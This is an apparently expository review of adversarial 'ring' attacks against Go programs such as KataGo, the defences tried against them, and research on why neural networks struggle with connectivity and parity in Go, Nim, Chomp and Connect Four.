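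The original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Both the transformer and a convolutional program that the researchers trained for comparison became vulnerable early in training and showed no sign of recovering as they grew stronger. The convolutional program became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so the transformer may have been slightly more robust.

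In a test on an 11×11 board, the transformer's error depended on whether the ring was closed. At 512 visits, it gave White a 79.9% chance of winning a ring position that Black was winning. When the researchers changed one stone so that the ring no longer closed, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was roughly right. With 2,048 visits, the transformer judged the original position correctly too. Since the transformer also made this error, convolution can't be the only cause of the weakness, though Tseng and colleagues didn't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would remove it.

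*ResTNet* (2024) reports a better result for a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. In 24 games containing rings, this network reduced the probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. But the test used an existing adversary that had trained against KataGo, and Wu's repair also looked successful against an existing adversary.

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences outside Go by running the same 432 attackers, which differed only in their training settings, against agents trained with each defence. The strongest 5% of attackers against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another, so an attack tuned for one program can make another look much safer than it is.

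### What attack and defence cost

The table compares the main attacks. The last column gives the attacker's training compute as a share of the victim's, and includes the compute used to train any earlier adversary the attacker built on.

| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of victim's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
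| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round victim | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine-round victim | Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Wang and colleagues had put the original attack at 14% of KataGo's training compute, but they used a lower estimate of that compute. The transformer is an exception because it trained for only 563 V100-days, while the adversary that attacks it needed 409 V100-days of extra training on top of the original adversary's 2,223. The attack therefore takes less compute than training the transformer only if the attacker already has the original adversary.

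Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 V100-days and training the victims took 282, a ratio of about 18 to 1. This favours the defender once an attack is known. But a defender who wants protection in advance has to find the attacks too, and so needs the compute for both sides, while an attacker needs only one attack that works.

Tseng and colleagues concluded that attackers have the advantage. They also argued that if researchers can't make a program robust in a game as self-contained as Go, doing so in open-ended applications will probably be even harder.

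The defences made attacks less effective. At 4,096 visits, the best attack in these experiments won 97% of games against the undefended network, 75% against the May 2024 network and 59% against the nine-round victim. *Beyond the Board* adds that the new attacks took more computation to find. This is true of the ring attacks that work against deep search. Those against the defended KataGo networks took between 3,671 and 7,337 V100-days in total, compared with 2,223 for the original attack. The gift and atari attacks took less than the original, but deeper search defeats them.

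Kellin Pelrine, who had learned to play the original attack himself, also found some of the new attacks harder to copy. He could make the gift attack work when KataGo used one visit per move, but failed at 256 and 512 visits. The retrained ring attack took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. The larger ring was easier, and he beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. He found it easier still to beat the transformer at 65,536 visits.

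Even with these gains, the programs are still less robust than humans. Tseng and colleagues judged that an amateur could defend against all of their attacks virtually every time. But the defences they tested were small in scale. Training the victim over the nine rounds took about 1.3% as much compute as training the original network, and well under 1% of KataGo's games started from ring positions. The experiments therefore show that small-scale repairs fail, but leave open whether a much larger effort would succeed.

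Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become robust if it trained against enough different attacks. They suggest looking for ways to find attacks with less computation and for training methods that help the program generalise better from each attack. They also suggest training against a population of opponents, or letting a deployed program keep learning while attackers probe it.

### KataGo since 2024

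The May 2024 network was the last that Tseng and colleagues tested. KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks that same month, but the researchers would have had to change their software to run them. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test in which an attacker trains against these newer networks, and Shin Jin-seo's match and Ke Jie's remarks are not substitutes for one.

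KataGo's design has also changed. KataGo's May release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), list experimental support for training transformers. *Transformers are here*, a post from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that KataGo has since released a transformer-based network, which gives stronger analysis and misreads fewer complicated fights. The post doesn't mention rings. The earlier transformer shows that the new design doesn't guarantee protection, but that result doesn't establish whether KataGo's network, which is different and stronger, is vulnerable.

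The release notes from April 2025 to May 2026 don't list a repair for ring attacks either. This is weak evidence, because Wu made his earlier repair by changing the training positions, not the software that users download. An optional feature added in October 2025 addresses blind spots in general. If a user explores a line of play and KataGo finds a move it had missed, it becomes more likely to find that move when the user returns to an earlier position. This helps with analysis after a game, but an opponent in a live game won't lead KataGo to the move it has missed.

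## Why Go networks misjudge groups of stones that form a ring

In early 2023 David Wu suggested that KataGo's network rates a doomed ring as safe because it counts the same liberties and eyes repeatedly. He thinks the network has learned a way of counting that is correct for groups that branch like a tree but fails when a group closes into a ring.

### Counting around a ring

Wu compares a convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring points layer by layer, to a game of telephone. To judge a large group, the network has to combine information from distant parts of the board, and information from ten points away needs about ten layers to arrive.

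A simple way to total a group's liberties is for each stone to pass a running count to its neighbours. In Wu's example, a stone hears from its east neighbour that there are three liberties in that direction. It has one liberty of its own, to the north, so it reports four to the west. From the west it hears of one liberty, so it reports two to the east. In symbols, stone $i$ sends its neighbour $j$ the message

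$$m_{i\to j}=c_i+\sum_{k\in N(i),\,k\neq j}m_{k\to i}.$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of liberties credited to stone $i$, with each liberty credited to only one stone, and $N(i)$ is the set of stones connected directly to $i$. Leaving $j$ out of the sum stops a stone from sending a neighbour's count back to it. If the group has no loops, the messages start at its tips, and once they have crossed the group, the correct total is available at every stone.

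A ring has no tips. Take a ring of 12 stones with three liberties, and follow only the messages that travel clockwise. At each step, a stone adds its own liberties to the count it received from the stone behind it, so after $t$ steps its count covers the last $t$ stones on the route. After 12 steps the messages have gone all the way round, but nothing tells them to stop:

| Steps | Count at the end of a straight chain of 12 stones | Count on a ring of 12 stones |
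|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 |
| 24 | 3 | 6 |
| 36 | 3 | 9 |

The chain's count stays at 3 because no message arrives from beyond its first stone. The ring also has only three liberties, but its count rises by 3 with every circuit. If messages travelled in both directions, the total would grow twice as fast. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks of layers, enough for this many steps. A real network would not follow the table exactly, since each layer learns its own rule and need not repeat the same addition.

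The same mistake would be more serious with eyes, because a group with two eyes is safe whatever surrounds it. Counting one eye twice is enough to make a doomed group look permanently safe.

Eyes may also matter more because KataGo doesn't have to count liberties from scratch. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary program code counts liberties and gives the network the results as inputs. A simple miscount therefore can't be the full explanation. But the network still has to judge eyes and estimate how many moves an opponent would need to capture a group. That number can be higher than the liberty count, because the opponent sometimes has to make a preparatory move before filling a liberty.

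### Why training favours the simpler rule

Another comment in the discussion that Wu joined compares two rules for counting liberties. The exact rule is to count each empty point next to the group once. The simpler rule is to move along the group from stone to stone, never turning back, and add up the liberties on the way, with a correction for empty points that the group touches from several sides. The two rules agree on groups without large loops. To make the simpler rule exact on rings, the network would have to store which points it had already counted.

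Programmers often leave out the same step. Code that explores a graph without recording which nodes it has visited is shorter and uses less memory. It works on trees but never stops if the graph contains a loop.

The extra memory could be large for a Go network. A full table showing which points on the board are connected would have $361\times361=130{,}321$ entries. One layer of the 2022 network holds 256 numbers for each point, or 92,416 in all. A network could use a more compact method, so this doesn't show that it can't use the exact rule, but a running count needs only a few numbers per point.

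Networks judge small rings correctly because a few layers are enough to cover an entire ring around a single-point eye, and because such rings appear constantly in training. By contrast, Wu estimates that a large ring whose safety is in doubt occurs naturally in less than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, he says, a notable case comes up only once every few years and tends to make the Go news.

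Even when a large ring does appear, the simpler rule is often right. Wu, posting as lightvector on the forum Life In 19x19, pointed out that many such rings are safe. This is partly because some *false eyes*, which an opponent can normally force the owner to fill, become real when the stones around them also connect through the rest of the ring.

Suppose one game in 1,000 contains a large ring, the ring is on the board for a quarter of the game, and the simpler rule misjudges one in five of these positions. The simpler rule then fails in one position out of 20,000, which adds at most 0.0002 to the average squared error of the value estimate. Learning the exact rule would therefore barely reduce the training loss.

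### Breaking the ring

The most direct evidence for Wu's hypothesis comes from editing positions. One participant in the discussion doubted the explanation because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties in its interior. Wu replied that this supports his explanation, because the network fails consistently only when a large ring is present. In the positions he compared, where one group surrounds another, KataGo misjudges the surrounding group when it links back to itself, but the error disappeared when he cut the ring without letting the inner group escape. It made no difference whether the surrounding group's liberties were mostly inside or outside.

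Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled version of this test. They used three positions, one built by hand, one from a human game against KataGo, and one based on the adversary's games. In each, they broke the ring by recolouring or moving one or two stones. They chose changes that left the best moves and the safety of every group unchanged and altered the score by at most a point. For the first two positions, many KataGo networks evaluated the original and altered versions very differently. Since so little else differed, the ring itself must cause much of the error.

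The boundary is less sharp than the simple counting rule predicts. In some games, KataGo misjudged a group that was still one stone short of a ring. The network may treat stones as connected when their owner can easily join them, as human players do, but no one has tested whether this explains the error.

Wang and colleagues also looked inside the network. Each layer produces 256 *channels*, and each channel is a map with one number, or *activation*, for every point on the board. They compared the activations for a position containing a ring with those for the same position after they broke the ring. At layer 26, two channels stood out because they changed across the entire board. Wu's later training on ring positions altered the same two channels. These channels showed nothing unusual in a control pair of positions, where the ring was already broken and the edit didn't affect it.

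These two channels at layer 26 respond to rings, but Wang and colleagues say they may not be the root cause of the error. The networks trained on ring positions begin to differ clearly from the earlier ones at about layer 21. A repeated count should also appear first along the ring, not over the whole board. The channels could hold a later result of the miscount, such as an estimate of who is winning. The researchers didn't change the channels to see whether KataGo's judgement would change too.

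The effect of Wu's training positions supports the part of his hypothesis about rare data. Adding them to a few tenths of a percent of games was enough to change the network's evaluations, so he inferred that such positions had been much rarer before. He chose many of the positions in contrasting pairs, with the same group but a different number of liberties or eyes, so that a network couldn't succeed by treating every ring as weak. But any blind spot caused by rare data might improve in the same way, so this result is only weak evidence about how the network counts.

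### Network design or self-play

Wu said he was more than 70% confident in the general idea that convolution and scarce data are the main reasons for the failure, even if the details of the counting rule are wrong. He said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better, since no one he knew had tried one in Go.

The transformer that Tseng and colleagues later trained also misjudged rings, so the failure doesn't require convolution. This strengthens the case that scarce data causes the failure, because the transformer also learned from ordinary self-play, where large rings are rare. It may have learned a similar shortcut in a different way, but no one has traced the calculation in either kind of network.

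Wu tried test positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, convolutional programs that other teams had trained independently, and all three also badly misjudged rings. The weakness is therefore not specific to KataGo's training run. But all of these programs learned by self-play, so the comparison can't separate the effects of network design from those of the training method.

One commenter in the discussion suggested that the two could combine in a network that can't recognise rings in general. After losing to rings in the top left corner, the network learns to be wary of that corner, so the attacker moves to the top right. The network then learns about the top right but forgets the top left, and the cycle continues. In the nine rounds of attack and defence that Tseng and colleagues ran, however, the defender didn't forget the earlier attacks and lost only to new variations of the ring.

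### Ladders

Go programs had trouble with long-range patterns before anyone found the ring attack. In a *ladder*, the attacker threatens to capture a group on the next move, and the defender has only one way to escape. After the escape, the same situation arises one point further along the diagonal. The chase crosses the board until the defender reaches the edge and loses the group, or connects to a friendly stone, called a *ladder breaker*, and gets away. Beginners learn ladders early, but xela writes in *How LZ reads out ladders* that reading one out can take about 60 moves.

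Wang and colleagues report that programs misread ladders even with thousands of search steps per move, although a ladder has almost no branches and so should suit a tree search. KataGo avoids most of the problem because its developers wrote a separate routine that reads ladders and gives the network the result. They could do this because ladders were well known and could be captured in an exact rule.

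Leela Zero has no such routine, so it is better suited to studying what a network learns by itself. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) examined its network without search, using 50 pairs of positions that differed in whether a single defending stone stood in the ladder's path. The network gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7% when the path was clear and 3.4% when it was blocked, so it can read at least simple ladders.

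Du then looked for the part of the network that carries information about the breaker. She ran the network on a clear position, but replaced some of its activations with those from the matching blocked position. If the replaced activations carry that information, the network should give the ladder move a lower probability. Replacing only channel 118 in the first five blocks produced 79.9% of the full effect on the move's log-probability. The next most important channel produced 15.7%.

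Information in Leela Zero can travel at most two points per block in any direction. In Du's main example, information about the ladder breaker needs at least four blocks to reach the start of the ladder, and the network's judgement forms about as soon as this limit allows. Du concluded that the network uses a simple heuristic and doesn't play the ladder out internally. When she moved an attacking stone so that no ladder existed, channel 118 hardly changed. The channel seems to detect a stone in one diagonal direction, while other parts of the network determine whether there is a ladder. The other three diagonal directions appear to have similar channels.

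Du studied only the simplest kind of breaker, and the network's other calculations were too spread out for her to trace in full. But her experiment shows that the channel affects the decision, and that kind of evidence is still missing for rings. She thought it would probably not be hard to get a rough idea of why the ring attack works. A group that studied a problem related to liberty counting at around the same time made little progress.

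Networks can learn more than fixed heuristics. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* reports that the network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this range varies greatly with the position.

### Connectedness and depth

Whether a group closes into a ring is a *global property*, meaning that it depends on the whole shape and cannot be determined from any small part. Connectedness is the standard example, and it is closely related to rings because a link between two stones is part of a ring if the stones stay connected when that link is removed.

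In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed a kind of perceptron that adds up weighted evidence from many small windows on an image and classifies the figure as connected if the total exceeds a threshold. They proved that no choice of weights lets it recognise connected figures in general.

A simple case shows why. Draw three long parallel bars. At the left end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom bar, and another link does the same at the right end. The figure is connected only if the two links go to different bars. If the bars are longer than any window, no window sees both ends, so the total evidence is

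$$S(a,b)=L(a)+M+R(b),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the positions of the left and right links, top ($T$) or bottom ($B$), and $M$ is the evidence from the unchanging middle. It follows that

$$S(T,B)+S(B,T)=S(T,T)+S(B,B).$$

The two figures on the left of this equation are connected, so both of their totals must be above the threshold. The two on the right are disconnected, so neither of their totals can be above it. That would make the left side larger than the right, so the perceptron must misjudge at least one of the four figures.

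Deep networks don't have this limit because their later layers can combine information from opposite ends of a figure, but long connections can still be hard for them. In 2018 Drew Linsley and colleagues introduced *Pathfinder*, a test of whether a network can tell if two dots in an image of several dashed curves are joined by the same curve. Standard feedforward networks did worse as the curves grew longer. A network with a single recurrent layer, which applies the same operation repeatedly, matched or beat much larger networks.

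For transformers, the central question is how many layers they need. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives the usual argument that a fixed number of layers limits what a transformer can compute. Circuits of fixed depth, built from gates that compare a sum with a threshold, can closely approximate any transformer with a fixed number of layers. Researchers commonly conjecture that such circuits can't decide whether two points in a graph are connected. If so, no fixed number of layers is enough for graphs of every size, unless the model can also write out intermediate steps.

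A modest increase in depth removes this obstacle. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, describe a transformer that decides connectivity by repeatedly doubling the length of the paths it knows about. Let $B_\ell(i,j)$ be true if a path of at most $2^\ell$ steps joins points $i$ and $j$. Then

$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j)\iff \text{there is some } k \text{ with } B_\ell(i,k)\text{ and }B_\ell(k,j).$$

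Each entry is true or false, so going round a ring a second time doesn't change it, as it would change the running count. Nine doublings cover paths of up to 512 steps, more than any path on a board of 361 points needs. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses $18+2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ layers for $n$ points, which comes to 36 for a Go board. It also needs $n^3$ blank input positions as working space, or about 47 million, so it proves that the computation is possible but isn't a practical design.

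This doubling depends on a transformer's ability to connect distant points directly. Graph neural networks usually pass messages only between neighbours, much as the stones do in Wu's example. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) shows that transformers can solve connectivity more efficiently than these networks can.

None of these limits explains why the transformer trained on Go misjudged rings. The conjecture concerns graphs of unlimited size, and a Go board is small. The transformer has 16 layers, fewer than the 36 in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, but other constructions may need fewer. The transformer might be able to represent the right rule without ever learning it.

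### When training selects the shortcut

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can decide connectivity in every graph where the shortest path between connected points is never longer than $3^L$ steps. With non-negative weights, it fails on some graphs that exceed this limit. Two layers can therefore handle paths of up to nine steps, and six layers can handle up to 729, enough for any path on a Go board.

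They then trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 points, linking each pair of points with a probability of 8%. On new graphs of the same kind, the models were almost always right about every pair. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten points, or two separate clusters of fully linked points, they almost always got at least one pair wrong. The longest path in these graphs is nine steps, which is short enough for a two-layer model to handle with the correct method.

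The models had learned a mixture of two methods. One traces paths through the graph, and the other counts each point's links and predicts that two points are connected if both have many. The second method is a shortcut that works well on typical random graphs but fails on graphs made of two separate clusters, where every point has many links but half of the pairs are unconnected.

Ye and colleagues traced the shortcut to training graphs that were too hard. When two connected points are more than nine steps apart, a two-layer model can't follow the path between them, but it can reduce its error by counting links. Training on these examples therefore strengthens the shortcut, while training on disconnected graphs weakens it, because there it predicts connections that don't exist. When the researchers left out graphs with paths longer than nine steps, the same kind of model learned a method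 that also worked on the separate chains, and it did better on the separate clusters. A small share of overly hard graphs did no harm, at least in their simplified model.

In a different task, transformers learned the right method without such help. Merrill and Sabharwal trained them to track the combined effect of a long sequence of rearrangements of five objects, and the length the models could handle grew with depth roughly as the theory predicted. So whether a network learns a rule it can represent depends on the task and the training data.

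In Go, the data problem was that self-play had almost never produced certain examples, so Wu added them. Ye and colleagues instead removed examples that the model couldn't solve, and their result suggests a possible risk in Wu's approach. If a ring position is too hard for the network to work out properly, training on it may reward a new shortcut, such as treating rings of one particular size as unsafe. The nine-round defender may have learned such a shortcut, though no one has examined its network to find out.

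### Whether the network has the concept of a liberty

The ring attack has also come up in a dispute over the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that some concepts, such as "tree", fit the world so well that very different learners will all arrive at them. One participant in the discussion that Wu joined argued that KataGo is evidence against the hypothesis. Few concepts are clearer than a liberty in Go, yet the network seems to have learned something that matches it in almost every normal game and differs from it on rings.

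The comment that compared the two counting rules gives a reason to doubt this argument. The exact rule is simpler to define, but the running count is simpler to compute. Ordinary games contain so few positions that distinguish the rules that a small difference in how easily a network learns each one could determine which it learns. On this view, KataGo is weak evidence about which rule a learner would adopt if its data separated the two.

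Another participant replied that the network had almost learned the natural concept and that training it to resist attacks would bring it closer. There is only limited support for this so far, since attackers kept finding rings that KataGo misjudged after the repairs.

In Wu's tests, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo made the same kind of mistake as KataGo, although they learned separately from it. This is some evidence that different learners converge, as the hypothesis predicts, but they appear to have converged on a shortcut. Their networks and training methods were similar, however, so they may share the mistake because of their design and not because the concept is natural.

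## Nim, Chomp and Connect Four: strong play compared with perfect play

Researchers had to find KataGo's blind spots by training attackers or building test positions. In smaller games with exact solvers, they can count an agent's errors without looking for an opponent that exploits them.

### The winning rule in Nim

In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from heaps. On each turn a player takes one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find out who is winning, write the heap sizes in binary and count the 1s in each column:

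| Heaps 3, 5 and 6 | Heaps 3, 5 and 7 |
|---|---|
| 3 = 011 | 3 = 011 |
| 5 = 101 | 5 = 101 |
| 6 = 110 | 7 = 111 |
| 1s per column: 2, 2, 2 | 1s per column: 2, 2, 3 |

The player to move loses against perfect play if every column has an even number of 1s, and can win otherwise. The bitwise exclusive-or, written $\oplus$, checks this by putting a 1 under each column with an odd number of 1s and a 0 under the others. The result is called the *nim-sum*. Here $3\oplus5\oplus6=0$, so the player to move loses, while $3\oplus5\oplus7=1$, so the player to move can win by taking one counter from any heap.

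The rule works because a move changes only one heap, which always changes the nim-sum in at least one column, so every move from a nim-sum of zero leads to a nonzero one. From a nonzero nim-sum $X$, some heap $h$ has a 1 in the leftmost column where $X$ has a 1, and reducing that heap to $h\oplus X$ makes the nim-sum zero. A player who does this every turn eventually leaves an empty board and wins.

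Each column poses a *parity* problem, which is to determine whether a count is odd or even. If every heap has one counter, the player to move wins exactly when the number of heaps is odd, so removing any heap flips the answer. With larger heaps, taking a single counter from any heap in a losing position makes it a winning one.

Seeing only some of the heaps doesn't help a player tell who is winning either. Suppose three heaps each have between zero and seven counters, chosen at random, and one heap is hidden. Whatever the other two contain, exactly one of the eight possible sizes for the hidden heap gives a nim-sum of zero, so the chance that the position is losing is always one in eight. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) contrast this with Go and chess, where seeing part of the board usually gives some idea of who is ahead.

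### Self-play on larger Nim boards

Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style agents on Nim boards with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap board started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The six-heap board added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap board added heaps of 11 and 13. There are 3,840 possible positions with five heaps and 645,120 with seven. The agents used an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the board one symbol at a time, and searched with 50 to 100 simulations per move.

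Both networks got worse quickly as the number of heaps grew. The policy network's first choice was optimal far more often than a random move with five heaps, but barely more often with seven. The value network's accuracy at telling winning positions from losing ones fell from 90% with five heaps to just over 60% with six and about 50% with seven.

A network that rated every five-heap position as a win would also be right 90% of the time, because only 384 of the 3,840 positions are losing for the player to move. The policy results are better evidence of what the agents learned.

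To test whether the network or self-play was at fault, Zhou and Riis then replaced the network with lookup tables that had a separate entry for each position. On the five-heap board, the table's top-ranked move was optimal in about 80% of positions, roughly twice the network's rate. Self-play had therefore produced useful training data, but the network generalised poorly from it. A lookup table can't generalise at all, so it would not solve the problem on boards with too many positions to visit.

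In another test, each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the agent learned this within ten training iterations. This version removes parity, but it also has a much simpler winning strategy, so the result doesn't show that parity alone caused the agent's difficulty with ordinary Nim.

### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis call a player a *champion* if it gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position. An *expert* plays perfectly from any position. A champion can misplay many positions, as long as it never lets a game reach them.

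One example is a Nim board with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The winning first move is to take both counters from the larger heap. After that, every turn removes a heap of one, so neither player can make a mistake. An agent can become a champion by memorising this one move, but an expert must also know what to do when the larger heap is still there and any number of the others have gone. That requires working out whether the number of single-counter heaps left is odd or even.

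By this definition, a champion has zero exploitability from the starting position. KataGo is not a champion, because the ring attack beats it from an empty board. Zhou and Riis did not show that their Nim agents were champions either. They used Elo ratings from games between an agent and its earlier versions, and a rising rating shows only that the agent was getting better at beating those versions.

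### Why parity is hard to learn

Zhou and Riis cite several theoretical studies of why networks struggle to learn parity by gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. The basic argument is short. Write each of $n$ random bits as +1 or −1, so that the parity of a chosen set $S$ of bits is their product, $\chi_S(x)$. If a network $f_\theta$ is trained to reduce half the average squared error, the gradient for one parameter is

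$$\mathbb{E}[f_\theta\,g]-\mathbb{E}[\chi_S\,g],\qquad g=\frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial\theta_j}.$$

Only the second term depends on which parity the network is supposed to learn. The $2^n$ possible parities are uncorrelated with each other, which gives

$$\sum_S \mathbb{E}[\chi_S\,g]^2=\mathbb{E}[g^2].$$

The squares therefore average $\mathbb{E}[g^2]/2^n$. With 30 bits, this is about a billionth of $\mathbb{E}[g^2]$, so the gradient is almost the same whichever parity is correct.

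This is an average over all possible parities, so a particular network might still learn one of them easily. It also assumes random inputs, whereas self-play includes many nearly finished games that are easier to judge. But self-play also introduces wrong labels, because a player can win from a lost position if the opponent makes a mistake. Zhou and Riis cite their own earlier finding that even a modest rate of wrong labels can leave a network predicting parity no better than chance.

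Transformers have a further difficulty with parity. In 2020, Michael Hahn proved that under two formal models of attention, no transformer can compute it for inputs of every length. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) describes one reason. Attention averages over the input, so without a normalisation step, flipping one of $n$ bits changes the output at any other position by an amount proportional to $1/n$. This effect shrinks as the input gets longer, even though flipping any single bit always changes the parity.

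Later work avoided this limit. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that four layers can compute parity under fairly realistic assumptions, and that one layer never can. Since transformers can represent the rule, the remaining question is why training rarely finds it.

Hahn and Rofin's answer uses *average sensitivity*, the average number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped. For parity this is $n$, since every bit matters. For a majority vote it grows only like $\sqrt{n}$, because one vote seldom decides the result. They proved that if a sufficiently wide transformer computes a function with outputs of +1 and −1, a tiny random change to its parameters changes its outputs on very long inputs by a mean squared amount of at least about

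$$\frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{n}.$$

For parity, the bound is 1, the same error as a model that always answers 0. The parameter settings that compute parity are therefore isolated, and gradient descent is unlikely to reach them. The bound for a majority vote shrinks towards zero as the input grows, which fits the finding that transformers learn majority votes well.

Writing out intermediate steps makes parity much easier to compute, according to *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025). A model that keeps a running parity needs only the previous parity and the next bit at each step.

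The transformer results don't explain why the Nim agents failed, because those agents used recurrent networks. Hahn and Rofin note that recurrent networks learn parity easily and handle longer inputs correctly. Wrong labels from self-play may have caused some of the failure. Another possible cause is that the input showed each heap as a row of 1s and 0s, one for each counter, so the network had to convert heap sizes to binary before it could apply the rule.

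Showing the network the previous position as well can help. If the nim-sum was zero before the opponent reduced a heap from $h$ to $h'$, it is now $h\oplus h'$, so the network can compute it from the changed heap alone. The web page *NIM*, which draws on Riis's research, reports that a network given only the current position tends to stay near chance, while one given both positions can learn to restore the nim-sum to zero.

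### Chomp and Connect Four

Kong and colleagues checked AlphaZero-style agents against exact solvers in Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it along with every remaining square in the rectangle below and to its right. The player who has to take the top-left square loses.

In both Nim and Chomp, both players always have the same moves available. A classical theorem shows that any position in such a game behaves like a single Nim heap. The size of that heap is the position's *Grundy number*, the smallest whole number that is not the Grundy number of any position one move away. If the Grundy number is zero, the player to move loses. Chomp has no known simple formula for these numbers on rectangular boards, so the solver computes them recursively.

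Kong and colleagues first tried square boards, where a simple strategy wins. In their sample game on a 9×9 board, the agent playing first began by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one. This left an L shape with two equal arms, which is equivalent to Nim with two equal heaps. It then copied each of its opponent's moves on the other arm and made no mistakes.

Rectangular boards don't have this symmetry, and the agents did much worse. The table compares the plain agent with one that also trained on the solver's best moves:

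| Game | Agent | Error-free games | Optimal moves in full games | Optimal moves in randomly reached positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Plain | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | Solver-trained | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Plain | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Solver-trained | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Plain | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 14 of 35 |
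| Chomp, 10×11 | Solver-trained | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |

The Chomp percentages count only positions where a winning move exists. The plain agent usually got the first move wrong but played accurately near the end, when few squares were left. Giving it the last three positions helps in Nim but did not help in Chomp. Kong and colleagues suggest that this is because a move in Chomp can change many rows at once, so recent positions don't reveal a simple rule.

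The solver-trained agents used the same kind of network and the same search, so their success on the 10×11 board suggests that the network could represent good play but ordinary self-play didn't teach it. In the finished Connect Four agent's games, a player went on to win from 14.4% of the positions that the solver rated as lost. Training on such results would teach the value network the wrong values for those positions. But the rate was only 3% to 4% in the plain agents' Chomp games, where a larger share of moves were wrong, so misleading results probably aren't the whole explanation.

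The solver-trained 10×11 agent also shows why the distinction between champions and experts matters. It played all 60 games against itself perfectly but chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 randomly reached positions. The perfect games don't prove that it is a champion, because an opponent with a different style might reach positions that its own play avoids.

The Connect Four scores somewhat understate how well the agents played. The solver ranks the fastest win and the slowest loss highest, so a move that wins more slowly counts as an error. In one sample game, a slower winning move by the second player counted as an error even though it didn't change the result under perfect play.

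These agents were also small and had little training. Each Chomp agent trained on about 7,000 self-play games and each Connect Four agent on about 14,000, compared with 4.2 million in the KataGo run that Wu described. Kong and colleagues didn't test them against people or other programs, so their playing strength is unknown. We can't infer from their mistakes how often KataGo errs, and longer training might have removed some of those mistakes. Zhou and Riis say that they were trying to diagnose a difficulty, not to prove that AlphaZero-style programs can't master Nim. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) adds that their results don't diminish the achievements of self-play in chess and Go.

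### KataGo against an exact solver

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, tested KataGo on Go endgames that a solver can handle. Safe stones divide the contested parts of the board into separate areas, so the solver can analyse each area and combine the results to find the best move. Husna and Müller began with 22 difficult problems from a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe, in which White can win by half a point with perfect play. They also used 22 modified versions with clearer boundaries, and two larger sets of mostly easier positions.

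| Positions | Number | Correct without search | Correct with 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The easier positions often have four to ten winning moves, while the hard ones have only one or two. Husna and Müller also had KataGo, using 500 visits per move, play against the solver. KataGo kept its win in 90.8% of games from the perfect-game positions and in every game from the simplified ones. A small error rate adds up when every move matters, so a player that chose correctly 98.3% of the time would get through six independent decisions without a mistake only about 90% of the time.

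Some of KataGo's errors were systematic. Husna and Müller found that it misjudged the relative value of moves in long corridors and often chose a simple capture that was worth slightly less. But the hardest positions came from a book of puzzles, and half a point decided the result. The study doesn't show how often such mistakes make KataGo lose ordinary games or whether an opponent could steer it into them, and it didn't test people on the same problems.

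Strong programs failed this kind of check long before AlphaZero. Husna and Müller cite Awari, a board game that John Romein and Henri Bal solved in 2002. Two leading programs that people had thought almost perfect turned out to choose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

### When tree search makes up for a poor network

Search can correct a network's mistake if it examines the right move often enough and the network evaluates the positions after it accurately. Zhou and Riis tested Leela Chess Zero on a chess position built to work like a small Nim game. The policy network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4% and the winning move 20.7%. But the value network gave White a 90.3% chance of winning after the winning move, and the search switched to that move after examining three positions.

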